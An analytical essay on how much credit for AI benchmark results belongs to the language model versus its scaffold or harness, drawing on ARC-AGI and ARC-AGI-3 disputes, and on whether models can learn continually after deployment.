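Greenblatt replied with an imaginary dialogue. A skeptic about *human* intelligence says that people will never do anything as impressive as going to the moon. When someone mentions the 1969 landing, the skeptic credits it to humans plus culture, organisations and science, rather than to humans themselves. The other speaker asks for a technical feat that a fairly straightforward organisation of smart people couldn't manage within 15 years, and the skeptic can't name one. If nobody can say what the combined system will fail to do, it hardly matters whether we credit the people or the organisation.

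Greenblatt acknowledged that real skeptics often have something in mind. He wanted to know what they thought a descendant model, perhaps with further training, would still be unable to do in a relatively simple scaffold.

JWS replied with the example of CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A planning program works out its moves, and a language model writes its messages to other players. JWS wouldn't call that an LLM solution, and thought that any system with enough scaffolding eventually becomes something other than an LLM. Developers can scale a transformer by adding layers or training it for longer, but they have no comparable way to scale a collection of hand-built parts.

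JWS also partly accepted the conclusion Greenblatt had meant to be absurd. Under the theory of *distributed cognition*, thinking can be spread across people, tools and institutions, so perhaps humans alone didn't reach the moon. JWS called the difference between a model and a model with extras "possibly an important crux", and predicted some things such systems wouldn't do in the near future.

### Why removing a part doesn't divide the credit

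On the semi-private puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly and 43% in Greenblatt's scaffold. Removing the scaffold therefore lowers the score by 38 points, and removing the model lowers it by all 43, since nothing is left to write the programs. These losses add up to 81 points, so they can't be each part's share of the 43.

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, makes such numbers add up by averaging what each part contributes over every order in which the parts could be added. It gives GPT-4o 24 points and the scaffold 19. But we can't tell from this division how the system would do on another task or with a better model.

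Replacing part of a system is more informative than removing it. Greenblatt expected his scaffold to score almost nothing with GPT-2 or GPT-3, because they could barely write code. He expected a much smaller drop with Llama 3 70B. Liukis's brute-force search reached a similar score to Greenblatt's system without a language model, but only because a person had designed a programming language for the puzzles.

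The two also meant different things by "hard". Greenblatt noted that hundreds or perhaps thousands of researcher-years had gone into improving GPT-4o, far more than his own effort. But that work benefits every task GPT-4o performs, while his prompts help only with ARC. JWS has the better argument here, because a claim about general intelligence depends on how much skilled human work each *new* kind of task requires.

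The moon analogy has a similar weakness, because people built the organisations that took people to the moon, but GPT-4o didn't build its scaffold. The analogy would be much stronger for a model that wrote its own scaffold.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether a scaffold works on tasks its author never saw, whether a person or the model wrote it, and whether it helps less as models improve. There was little evidence on these questions in 2024, and much of what we have now comes from ARC-AGI-3.

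### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier puzzles with small games (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and, each turn, presses a key, clicks a square or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the goal or the controls. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a public game in which clicking a tile changes its colour. The player has to discover that small patterned tiles specify which of their neighbours must match a reference colour. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

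There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it only if at least two of them finished it on first sight.

The score rewards learning from few moves. If a fairly typical successful person finished a level in h moves and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

An AI that needs 20 moves where the person needed 10 scores 25%. If it needs 50, it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run there. Thinking doesn't count as a move, and later levels count for more. A total of 50% therefore doesn't mean the AI finished half the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

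ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. For the official leaderboard, it gave every model the same short prompt and allowed no tools or special harness. The best score at launch was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

ARC Prize had two reasons for excluding harnesses. First, a designer who has seen the public games can build in their solutions. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Second, a designer who hasn't seen a particular game can still build in strategies for games of this kind, so the score partly measures the designer's intelligence.

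ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three ARC Prize lists, so the harness apparently did carry over to one unfamiliar game. ARC Prize concluded that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones, but this example is better evidence that such help is unreliable than that it never transfers.

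### 62.7% or 99.9%

Even a test with "no harness" needs software to carry text from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's software, now called the *Standard* harness, kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI objected to both choices in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game from scratch at every move because it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses both features in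 its products.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its *Provider Adapter* harness uses whatever context-management features the model's developer supplies, which for Astra meant the same two. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run (here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
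|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the Adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points. At maximum effort in the Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

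OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and says that its two settings match real use and don't specifically target the benchmark. ARC Prize concluded that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Adapter shows what a model can do with the features designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It called Astra a step change but not AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

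OpenAI's results table listed Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra led by 55 points, not 92. The comparison spread widely, and the technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

OpenAI seems to have the stronger case in arguing that the Adapter is a legitimate addition. The Adapter contains no advice about the games and would work equally well for any long task. It mostly lets the model keep its earlier thoughts from one move to the next, as human players do. Still, the Standard harness let Astra write itself any notes, and in many cases those notes evidently weren't good enough. The lower score matters to a developer who needs a model to work through a plain text interface.

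### Which part of the harness helped?

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) breaks down the gap between the two harnesses, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. For this model, the gap was 63 points.

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed about 27 of those points. The Standard harness also includes a sentence inviting the model to repeat in its reply anything it will need later. Using that sentence together with the summaries closed another 27. Replacing the sentence with the model's own earlier reasoning closed the remaining 36.

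These contributions add up to 90 points, more than the 63-point gap, because notes and retained reasoning can partly substitute for each other. In Greenblatt's case the credit also exceeded the total, but there it was because each part depended on the other. Each configuration was run only once per game, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a single sentence in a prompt may have accounted for almost half the gap.

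Lencevicius also ran a much larger controlled test of when losing old text matters. A model saw a fact early in an episode and had to use it later, after a harness with limited room for text had dropped it. The model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in 15 when it couldn't, about what guessing would achieve. With a second company's model, successes fell from 200 to none.

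A harness can make a task impossible by dropping a fact the model needs later. A better model could only have helped by writing the fact down before the harness dropped it.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Several research groups have built much more elaborate harnesses for the public games. Some of these keep a complete record of play, and others have the model write and test a program that simulates the game. Their results, which Lehmann and Vahdati collect, make it possible to compare models across different amounts of help:

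| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, history summarised | Harness designed with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | No figure |

Sol's scores are from the public games and Astra's from the semi-private ones. (The sets aren't interchangeable, and ARC Prize has at different times described each as the harder one.)

Human-guided design raised Sol's score by about 62 points over the simpler settings, but it could raise Astra's by at most a tenth of a point. Poetiq's harness lost its advantage on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way.

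But the two general settings helped Astra *more* than Sol, by 37 points compared with 25. A likely explanation is that the elaborate harnesses supply ways of approaching a game, which a better model can find without them, while the general settings preserve what the model has worked out. A better model works out more that is worth preserving. If so, task-specific scaffolds should lose their value as models improve, and general ones should keep it for longer.

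A score can't exceed 100%, so the table can't show whether a human-guided harness would help Astra on harder games. Some of the designers also used the public games to choose between versions of their systems, which probably inflates the scores in the last column.

JWS's point about scaling looks weaker in light of these results. Nobody can scale a hand-built strategy by adding layers, but ARC Prize expects the best general ideas to move from outside harnesses into developers' own software and then into the models. Chain of thought, for example, began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it. A scaffold whose ideas move into the model this way is an early version of something developers can scale.

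Credit becomes even harder to divide between the model and the scaffold once the model's weights contain an idea that someone first wrote as a scaffold.

### Harnesses that models write

Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models can do the engineering themselves. They state JWS's complaint more precisely, arguing that if an engineer has to redesign the harness for every new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding.

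1. A model starts with an almost empty folder of code, instructions for connecting to the games, and a general-purpose coding harness.
2. It writes a complete harness for playing ARC-AGI-3. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error logs and may repair it.
3. The same model plays five development games through its harness.
4. It receives the scores and records of play, and revises the code. It then does this a second time.
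5. The researchers run all three versions on 20 other games, whose results the model never sees.

Nobody edited the code or gave advice between stages, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, making 27 runs.

The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Astra's scored between 92.6% and 97.6%, so for this model at least, a person no longer has to write the scaffold, but they didn't beat the simple Adapter. Claude Opus 5's harnesses averaged 40% after two revisions, compared with 100% for a human-guided harness around the same model. For Opus 5, much of the best system's success still depended on its human designers, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

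Models were much worse at improving a harness than at writing one. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 on the others, a gain small enough to be chance. One revision raised a Sol harness's score from 29% to 54%, while another lowered one from 44% to 22%. The instructions allowed models to keep their existing version, but none ever did. Choosing whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points.

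The researchers also swapped parts instead of removing them, by having some models play through harnesses that others had written. Sol's harnesses didn't help two weaker models, Terra and Luna, and harnesses written by a Sonnet model still scored near zero when Sol played through them. Neither a good harness nor a strong model was enough on its own, which is good evidence for Greenblatt's view that both matter.

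*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting the harness change while the agent was playing. The comparison included a version of the same harness that could keep trying but couldn't change its memory. This matters because a system that rewrites itself usually also gets more attempts.

### Marcus's vindication

Gary Marcus answers the question of credit quite differently. He argues that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, that symbolic systems have the opposite strengths, and that AI needs both. He uses "symbolic system" to mean one that manipulates explicit variables and rules, such as an equation or a computer program. He has defended this combination, *neurosymbolic AI*, since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

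Marcus treats language models' failures without tools, as in Apple's puzzle experiment, as evidence against pure language models, and their successes when running code as evidence for neurosymbolic AI. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that OpenAI and xAI proved him right without meaning to.

Marcus made the same case about Claude Code in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes Claude Code's core as a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points, inside a deterministic loop, and says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. In a post that May, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

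Critics accuse Marcus of retreating from "language models are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that they benefit from a code interpreter. The record partly supports him. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be one tool among many, not that researchers should abandon it. He is also right that many people used to argue that scaling would make tools like code interpreters unnecessary.

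The size of Claude Code is weak evidence that the scaffold deserves the credit. A line count measures how much software there is, not how much worse the product would be with less of it. Marcus would need to compare Claude Code with a minimal harness around the same model.

A stronger objection is that the model usually decides what code to run and writes it. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. As Marcus would emphasise, an ordinary interpreter runs these programs reliably, but it would do the same with a useless program. The neural network does the difficult part, which is working out what the programs should do.

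In a related objection, Greenblatt argued in 2024 that if any use of a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, then human programmers are neurosymbolic too, since they are much worse at their jobs without one. Under that definition, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods would be true but uninteresting.

A defender of the broad definition replied that the claim could still turn out false. If someone gave ARC puzzles to a language model as prompts and got the right answers back, neurosymbolic methods wouldn't be necessary. That has now happened. Under the testing policy that ARC Prize published, models take ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without an agent harness, and ARC Prize leaves code execution off unless it says otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 under that policy. (ARC Prize can't see everything that happens behind a developer's interface, so it can't completely exclude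 hidden tools.)

Marcus could reply in two ways. He could say that Astra's notes are symbolic, as they appear to be. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3" was one instruction in an ordered plan. But if the notes are symbolic, a neural network has learned to manipulate symbols in text. That supports his view that intelligence needs symbols but undermines his view that networks need them supplied from outside. He could instead say that developers trained these models with programs that check answers. In that case, no leading model since o1 has been a pure language model, so his criticism of pure language models doesn't apply to these models.

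In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church", and researchers outside it disagree about whether it is the right direction. Sutton told Nature (in an article republished by Scientific American) that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake". His view fits how quickly hand-designed strategies became obsolete on ARC-AGI-3, though interpreters, test suites and proof checkers remain useful, which is consistent with Marcus's view.

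Marcus says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and is obviously not AGI, so he doesn't claim that today's combinations are enough. He wants a general-purpose system that can work out for itself what each situation requires. Greenblatt could accept that as a description of a good model in a straightforward scaffold.

### What would make a test fair

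After any result, a skeptic can credit a success to the scaffold and blame a failure on the model. An enthusiast can do the reverse. OpenAI blamed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, and its experiment largely bore this out, but the same excuse is available to any developer whose model does badly. A test can only settle such a dispute if both sides give up some of this freedom beforehand:

- **The scaffold comes first.** Its authors publish the code before they see the tasks, and any later change makes it a different system. ARC Prize's replay harness shows how little a perfect score means otherwise.
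- **The scaffold is general-purpose.** The same code runs on several unrelated kinds of work, such as games, software and accounts. Greenblatt himself expected a general scaffold to do substantially worse on ARC than his own.
- **The report states the full cost.** This includes the computation and also the hours people spent on prompts and tools. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000. A system that wins with ten times the budget may owe its success to neither the model nor the scaffold.
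- **At least two models run in at least two scaffolds, one of them minimal.** Without all four combinations, nobody can tell whether a better scaffold helps every model or only one.
- **The testers repeat the runs.** ARC Prize's policy relies on a single run. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of four points, so a smaller difference between two single runs means very little.
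- **Both sides say in advance what counts as a language model.** If the software that keeps Astra's reasoning between moves is part of the model, the model scored 99.9%. If it is part of a scaffold, the model scored 62.7%, and the 99.9% counts against the scaffold claim instead. Either choice is reasonable, as long as people make it before they see the scores.

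## Learning after deployment

A harness that kept GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from one move to the next let it solve almost all of ARC-AGI-3, but playing the games didn't change the model's weights, so the next user got the same model. A person usually gets better at a job over a year of doing it, and some skeptics think models' failure to learn this way is a bigger obstacle to general intelligence than any weakness in reasoning.

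The missing ability is *continual learning*, or lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Models already do *in-context learning*, in which they improve at a task using material in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. Much of the dispute is about whether in-context learning, helped by good records, can substitute for continual learning.

### The assistant who never improves

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than 100 hours on language-model tools for his podcast, which were meant to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs and complained that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what worked.

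He compares prompting to a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next beginner, who will never learn to play that way, however good the notes become. (The comparison is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and editing a transcript is mostly a matter of words.)

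Patel found that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next ones got better, but the improvement was gone when the session ended. Summaries didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

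Greenblatt replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but that both gaps were matters of degree and were shrinking. He also thought something other than learning usually held agents back, since in mid-2025 they couldn't match what a person does in three hours of software work. That has changed, as METR's time horizons show, so a lack of learning is more likely to be the main obstacle now than it was then.

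In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. That argument seems hasty, because companies have products to sell in the meantime and it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it. Patel anticipated the point about cost and answered that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, which nobody can teach in advance.

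By November 2026, Patel no longer expected models' weakness at learning to delay progress for long. A year earlier, he had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

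### Karpathy and Sutskever

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes his view that an agent should be like an employee or an intern. Karpathy said current agents couldn't do such a job, and he thought they lacked several abilities, including continual learning.

Two months later, Karpathy was much more impressed after trying the newest coding agents. He wrote that programming was changing dramatically and that programmers were contributing less and less of the code, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. Those agents had fixed weights, so a model can transform an occupation without learning on the job, though that doesn't make it an employee in Karpathy's sense.

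Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever also agreed with Patel about continual learning, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more optimistic that August.

Poor generalisation and fixed weights are separate problems. Patel's December essay describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. But a new colleague could probably learn the task from a short explanation and a few slides. If a model needed a thousand labelled slides, updating its weights after each one wouldn't help the lab much, because somebody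 would still have to label them all.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Greenblatt and JWS, who disagreed about how much credit GPT-4o deserved for its ARC-AGI score, also disagreed about whether it had learned anything while solving the puzzles. In his June 2024 post on the method, Greenblatt set out three claims that conflict with one another, given that his system solved half of the public puzzles:

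- Doing well on ARC-AGI requires real learning during the test.
- Sampling a moderate number of programs and keeping those that fit the examples doesn't supply that learning.
- Language models never learn while they run, because in-context learning isn't real learning.

Greenblatt rejects the claim that models never learn while they run. JWS was inclined to keep it and considered two ways to reject one of the other claims. Perhaps ARC-AGI doesn't require learning, since a lookup table of copied answers would score 100% without any. Or perhaps selecting programs counts as learning. JWS found neither answer satisfying. Chollet could more comfortably have accepted the second, because he thought program search was the part of such a system that adapts.

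Outside software that samples and tests programs can no longer explain the newest models' results on ARC-AGI-2, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the benchmark without such software. Either the model's training data contained so many similar puzzles that it had little left to learn, or it learned something from the examples in its prompt.

The two also argued about the word "learning". JWS didn't see how a model with frozen weights could be learning. Greenblatt pointed out that the computer's hardware doesn't change during training either, though everyone calls training "learning". In his view, a system can learn if it has some state that changes as it runs. When a model reads a prompt, that state is its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token.

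JWS objected that a model starts each new session without what it learned in the last one, and that enough useless text will push a lesson out of the context even within a session. Greenblatt answered that, by this standard, people don't learn anything in their first minute with a problem, since that learning is also a temporary state of their neurons.

Greenblatt seems right that in-context learning is a kind of learning, and JWS is right that it doesn't last by itself. But the loss at the end of a session depends partly on how developers build their products. A harness can save the full text and load it again later, which puts the model back in the same state. Making that learning permanent is then a problem of storage and cost, unless there are things a model with fixed weights can't learn from any amount of text.

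### Byrnes's stronger claim

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and argues that longer contexts and better notes help only with the first. He writes that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a teenager becomes a world expert.

His standard example of real learning is the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. It starts with random weights, and as it plays, an update rule keeps changing them to improve its later choices. It can reach expert level without any examples of expert play.

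Suppose developers train a transformer to predict a teacher network's moves as the teacher improves over a million steps, then freeze the transformer and let it play. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to keep improving until it plays in ways its teacher never did. Gradient descent no longer updates its weights, so to go on learning it would have to carry out the teacher's update rule millions of times using only its activations. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, and that an ideal learner able to search every possible program would find the teacher's algorithm. But a real transformer is limited to what its own layers can compute.

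A reader asked whether Byrnes's argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, since the title mentions only imitation. Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several things he believes. But he does hold the broader view that a language model's understanding has to be in its weights, and that thousands of tokens of reasoning at run time can't replace it.

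As a test, Byrnes proposes training a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it won't be able to answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Each sentence in them connects terms missing from the model's training text, such as "matrix" and "row operation", to other missing terms. A student's brain changes over weeks of study until the sentences make sense, but the model processes everything with the same weights each time it produces a token.

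One of the two main objections readers raised was that the model can write explanations for itself. If it works out what a matrix is and writes that down well, its early layers can absorb the idea quickly the next time. Byrnes replied that such notes are just more textbook material, and textbooks already explain what a matrix is. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

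Byrnes's argument is weaker here if he means that this is impossible. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps remove the limit that a fixed number of layers places on sequential work. A model could read the definition of a row operation, apply it to one row, write the result and move on, using one line of the textbook at a time. Byrnes grants that a model can follow a procedure it doesn't understand. Deciding which procedure to try is harder and may depend on dozens of new concepts at once. The model in his test might therefore manage many of the exercises and still be useless for research.

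The other objection was that his argument would once have ruled out too much. Ten years ago, it might have persuaded people that a transformer could never do eight hours of an expert's work on unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that this work involves no learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but he could say the same of almost any success. The linear algebra test, which nobody has run, is valuable because he has committed to a prediction.

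Researchers have tried to train models to learn in this way. In *algorithm distillation*, a transformer trains on records of other programs learning. Byrnes complains that researchers don't separate learning how to learn from copying what the original program eventually found out. He suggests cutting off the records before that program reaches its best play and seeing whether the transformer continues to improve. A reader who had offered one of these papers as a counterexample agreed that its graph didn't show this. Another reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and the network kept learning until step 100. That is some evidence that a network can learn a learning rule by imitation, but the rule is extremely simple.

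Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a model might still automate much of AI research without the ability he describes. The reader who had proposed the written explanations thought that this research may need few new concepts, because machine learning and statistics already have well-developed ones.

### What each addition stores

Developers have several ways to give a deployed model something like lasting experience.

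| Addition | What it stores | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full text of recent work | Everything past the limit | It becomes slow and expensive |
| Summaries | A short account of earlier work | Reasons and details that seemed minor | The model repeats or undoes work |
| Notes and skill files | Facts, instructions and scripts | Whatever the model didn't write down | Notes go out of date or teach the wrong lesson |
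| Retrieval | A large, searchable collection | Connections between the items | The search misses something, or the model doesn't understand it |
| Regular retraining | Changes to the weights of every copy | Most of the detail of any one job | New training damages old skills, and lessons arrive late |
| Weight updates in use | Changes to one copy's weights | Skills that the updates overwrite | The model learns from too few examples, or from mistakes |

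**Long contexts** are the simplest of these, and Amodei has suggested that they might be enough. The difficulty is memory. For every token in its context, a transformer stores numbers in a *KV cache* for use in processing later tokens. Baseten (2026), a company that sells infrastructure for running models, points out that this cache can quickly outgrow the weights. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the cache outgrows the model's 16 gigabytes of weights after about 122,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. The cache for fifty million tokens of work would take about 6.6 terabytes.

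Summaries save space, but each one can lose details. Suppose a harness summarises a session every half hour, and a detail has a 99% chance of surviving each summary. That detail has an 85% chance of surviving an eight-hour day and a 20% chance of surviving ten such days. Summaries are still much better than deleting old text, as Lencevicius found on ARC-AGI-3.

**Notes and skill files** stop this decay, because a line in a file stays until something changes it. A *skill file* contains instructions or code for a kind of task, and the harness loads it when that kind of task comes up. The forum essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job, without any breakthrough. Developers might also train models to take better notes. A model would do one task, write notes, do a related task with those notes,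 and earn a reward for success on both.

The evidence on whether models learn well this way is mixed. Lehmann and Vahdati's models gained little on new games from revising their own harnesses, while *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found clear benefits from revising one during play. Both experiments were far shorter than a hundred days at work.

A **retrieval** store can hold far more text than a context window. Retrieval works very well for facts, and in Lencevicius's test it fully compensated for a harness that dropped old text. Byrnes objects that looking up a fact isn't the same as understanding it. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of 1,000 textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he would need years to learn what a laser is.

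**Regular retraining** changes a model's weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Patel that companies could fine-tune their models on new data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of that data coming from real jobs. Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might specialise in different jobs and send what they learned back to a central model. This would give models an advantage over people, who can't merge their experience. Patel expects the returns to fall as more copies work in the same occupation, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to learn much that the others haven't.

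Central retraining works better for lessons that many users share than for the habits of one office. A company may also refuse to let its private code train a model that its competitors use. Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and by that standard a model that needs the experience of a million copies to learn one job shows little intelligence.

**Updating the weights during use** would give each copy of a model its own lasting experience. One danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new examples damages other skills that depend on the same weights. If the new examples come only from billing software, nothing in them corrects the damage to the model's French. There is also very little data. Fifty million tokens, only a few of which contain useful corrections, is about one three-hundred-thousandth of the pretraining data for the largest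 K2-Horizon model.

MindsAI's test-time training on ARC-AGI-1 has shown that updating a model's weights after deployment can be powerful. But the system learned each puzzle separately and didn't build up skill from one to the next.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to make in-context learning permanent. One copy of a model, the teacher, gets a task together with an expert's demonstration, while another copy, the student, gets only the task and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's probabilities for the same answer, so the student behaves more as if it had been given the demonstration. Because the student trains on its own answers, it doesn't have to copy text that it would never write. But the method can only teach what the model can already pick up from its context. If Byrnes is right that a textbook in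 the context isn't enough to understand a new field, the student can't gain that understanding from a teacher that was given the textbook.

Sakana, a Japanese AI company, uses a second network to produce the weight changes in one step. Its Doc-to-LoRA method, from February 2026, turns a document into a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might add two tables of 4,096 by 16, which together hold less than 1% as many numbers. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. A reader suggested that much larger adapters might hold whole new fields of knowledge, but the extra size wouldn't help unless the second network could produce the right weights to fill them.

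### The hundredth day

Suppose a company assigns a coding agent to its billing software, and the agent reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day. After 100 days, it has processed 50 million tokens. If its harness loads 25 kilobytes of notes at the start of each session, as Claude Code's does, those notes can hold about 6,000 tokens, or one for every 8,000 the agent has processed. Other files can hold more, but the agent has to open them when they are relevant.

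| What the agent could have learned | Can a notes file hold it? |
|---|---|
| The tests fail unless the database is running | Yes, in one line |
| Failed payments wait 90 seconds before a retry because the bank rejects faster ones | Yes, if the agent records the reason |
| How to prepare a monthly release | Yes, as a skill file with a script |
| The chief reviewer dislikes "clever" code | Partly |
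| Which small changes tend to cause trouble weeks later | Only as a few rough rules |
| A new way of thinking about the whole system | Disputed |

The delay before retrying a payment is like the optimisation that Patel lost. If the notes contain only "wait 90 seconds", an agent trying to speed up the software may remove the delay. If they also mention the bank, it probably won't. This failure comes from poor note-taking, which a better model could avoid.

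The reviewer's taste is harder to write down. If she left 60 comments over three months, a person who received them would have a good sense of what she would object to next. A rule like "Avoid clever code" conveys little of that. The agent could save all 60 comments and read them before each change, which might work quite well, since models are good at picking up a style from examples. But work on the hundredth day also depends on the taste of five other people, on old incidents and on the habits of several other teams, and examples of all these must share the model's limited context. Fine-tuning on the accepted and rejected changes might capture these preferences better than any list of rules.

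The blogger ezyang notes in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* that people and agents alike have to wait until a feature reaches its users to learn what happens. If a small change causes trouble three weeks later, the person who made it may remember feeling uneasy about it, but an agent will connect the two only if its notes or a search of the project's history happen to turn up the change. Ezyang expects progress on longer tasks to break from its trend once a job needs more context than a scaffold can supply as the agent works.

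Notes are easier to check and correct than weights. If the company changes banks on day 90, someone can delete the line about the 90-second delay. A lesson that training has spread across billions of weights is much harder to remove, and the company can't easily check what else the model has learned about its payments.

A company could measure how much its agent has learned by giving the same model the tasks of day 100 with and without the accumulated files. It could then compare the difference in performance with the difference between a new employee and one with a hundred days' experience. If the files gave the agent most of the improvement that experience gives the employee, Patel's objection would be much weaker for this kind of work. The result wouldn't weaken Byrnes's objection, because billing software rarely requires a concept that nobody has had before.

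### Would it still be a language model?

If a model learned on the job by changing its weights, both sides could say the result supported their view. Optimists would point out that it began as a language model. Byrnes has told a reader that if a loop of collecting data and running gradient descent worked, the learning would come from the code that runs the loop rather than from imitation.

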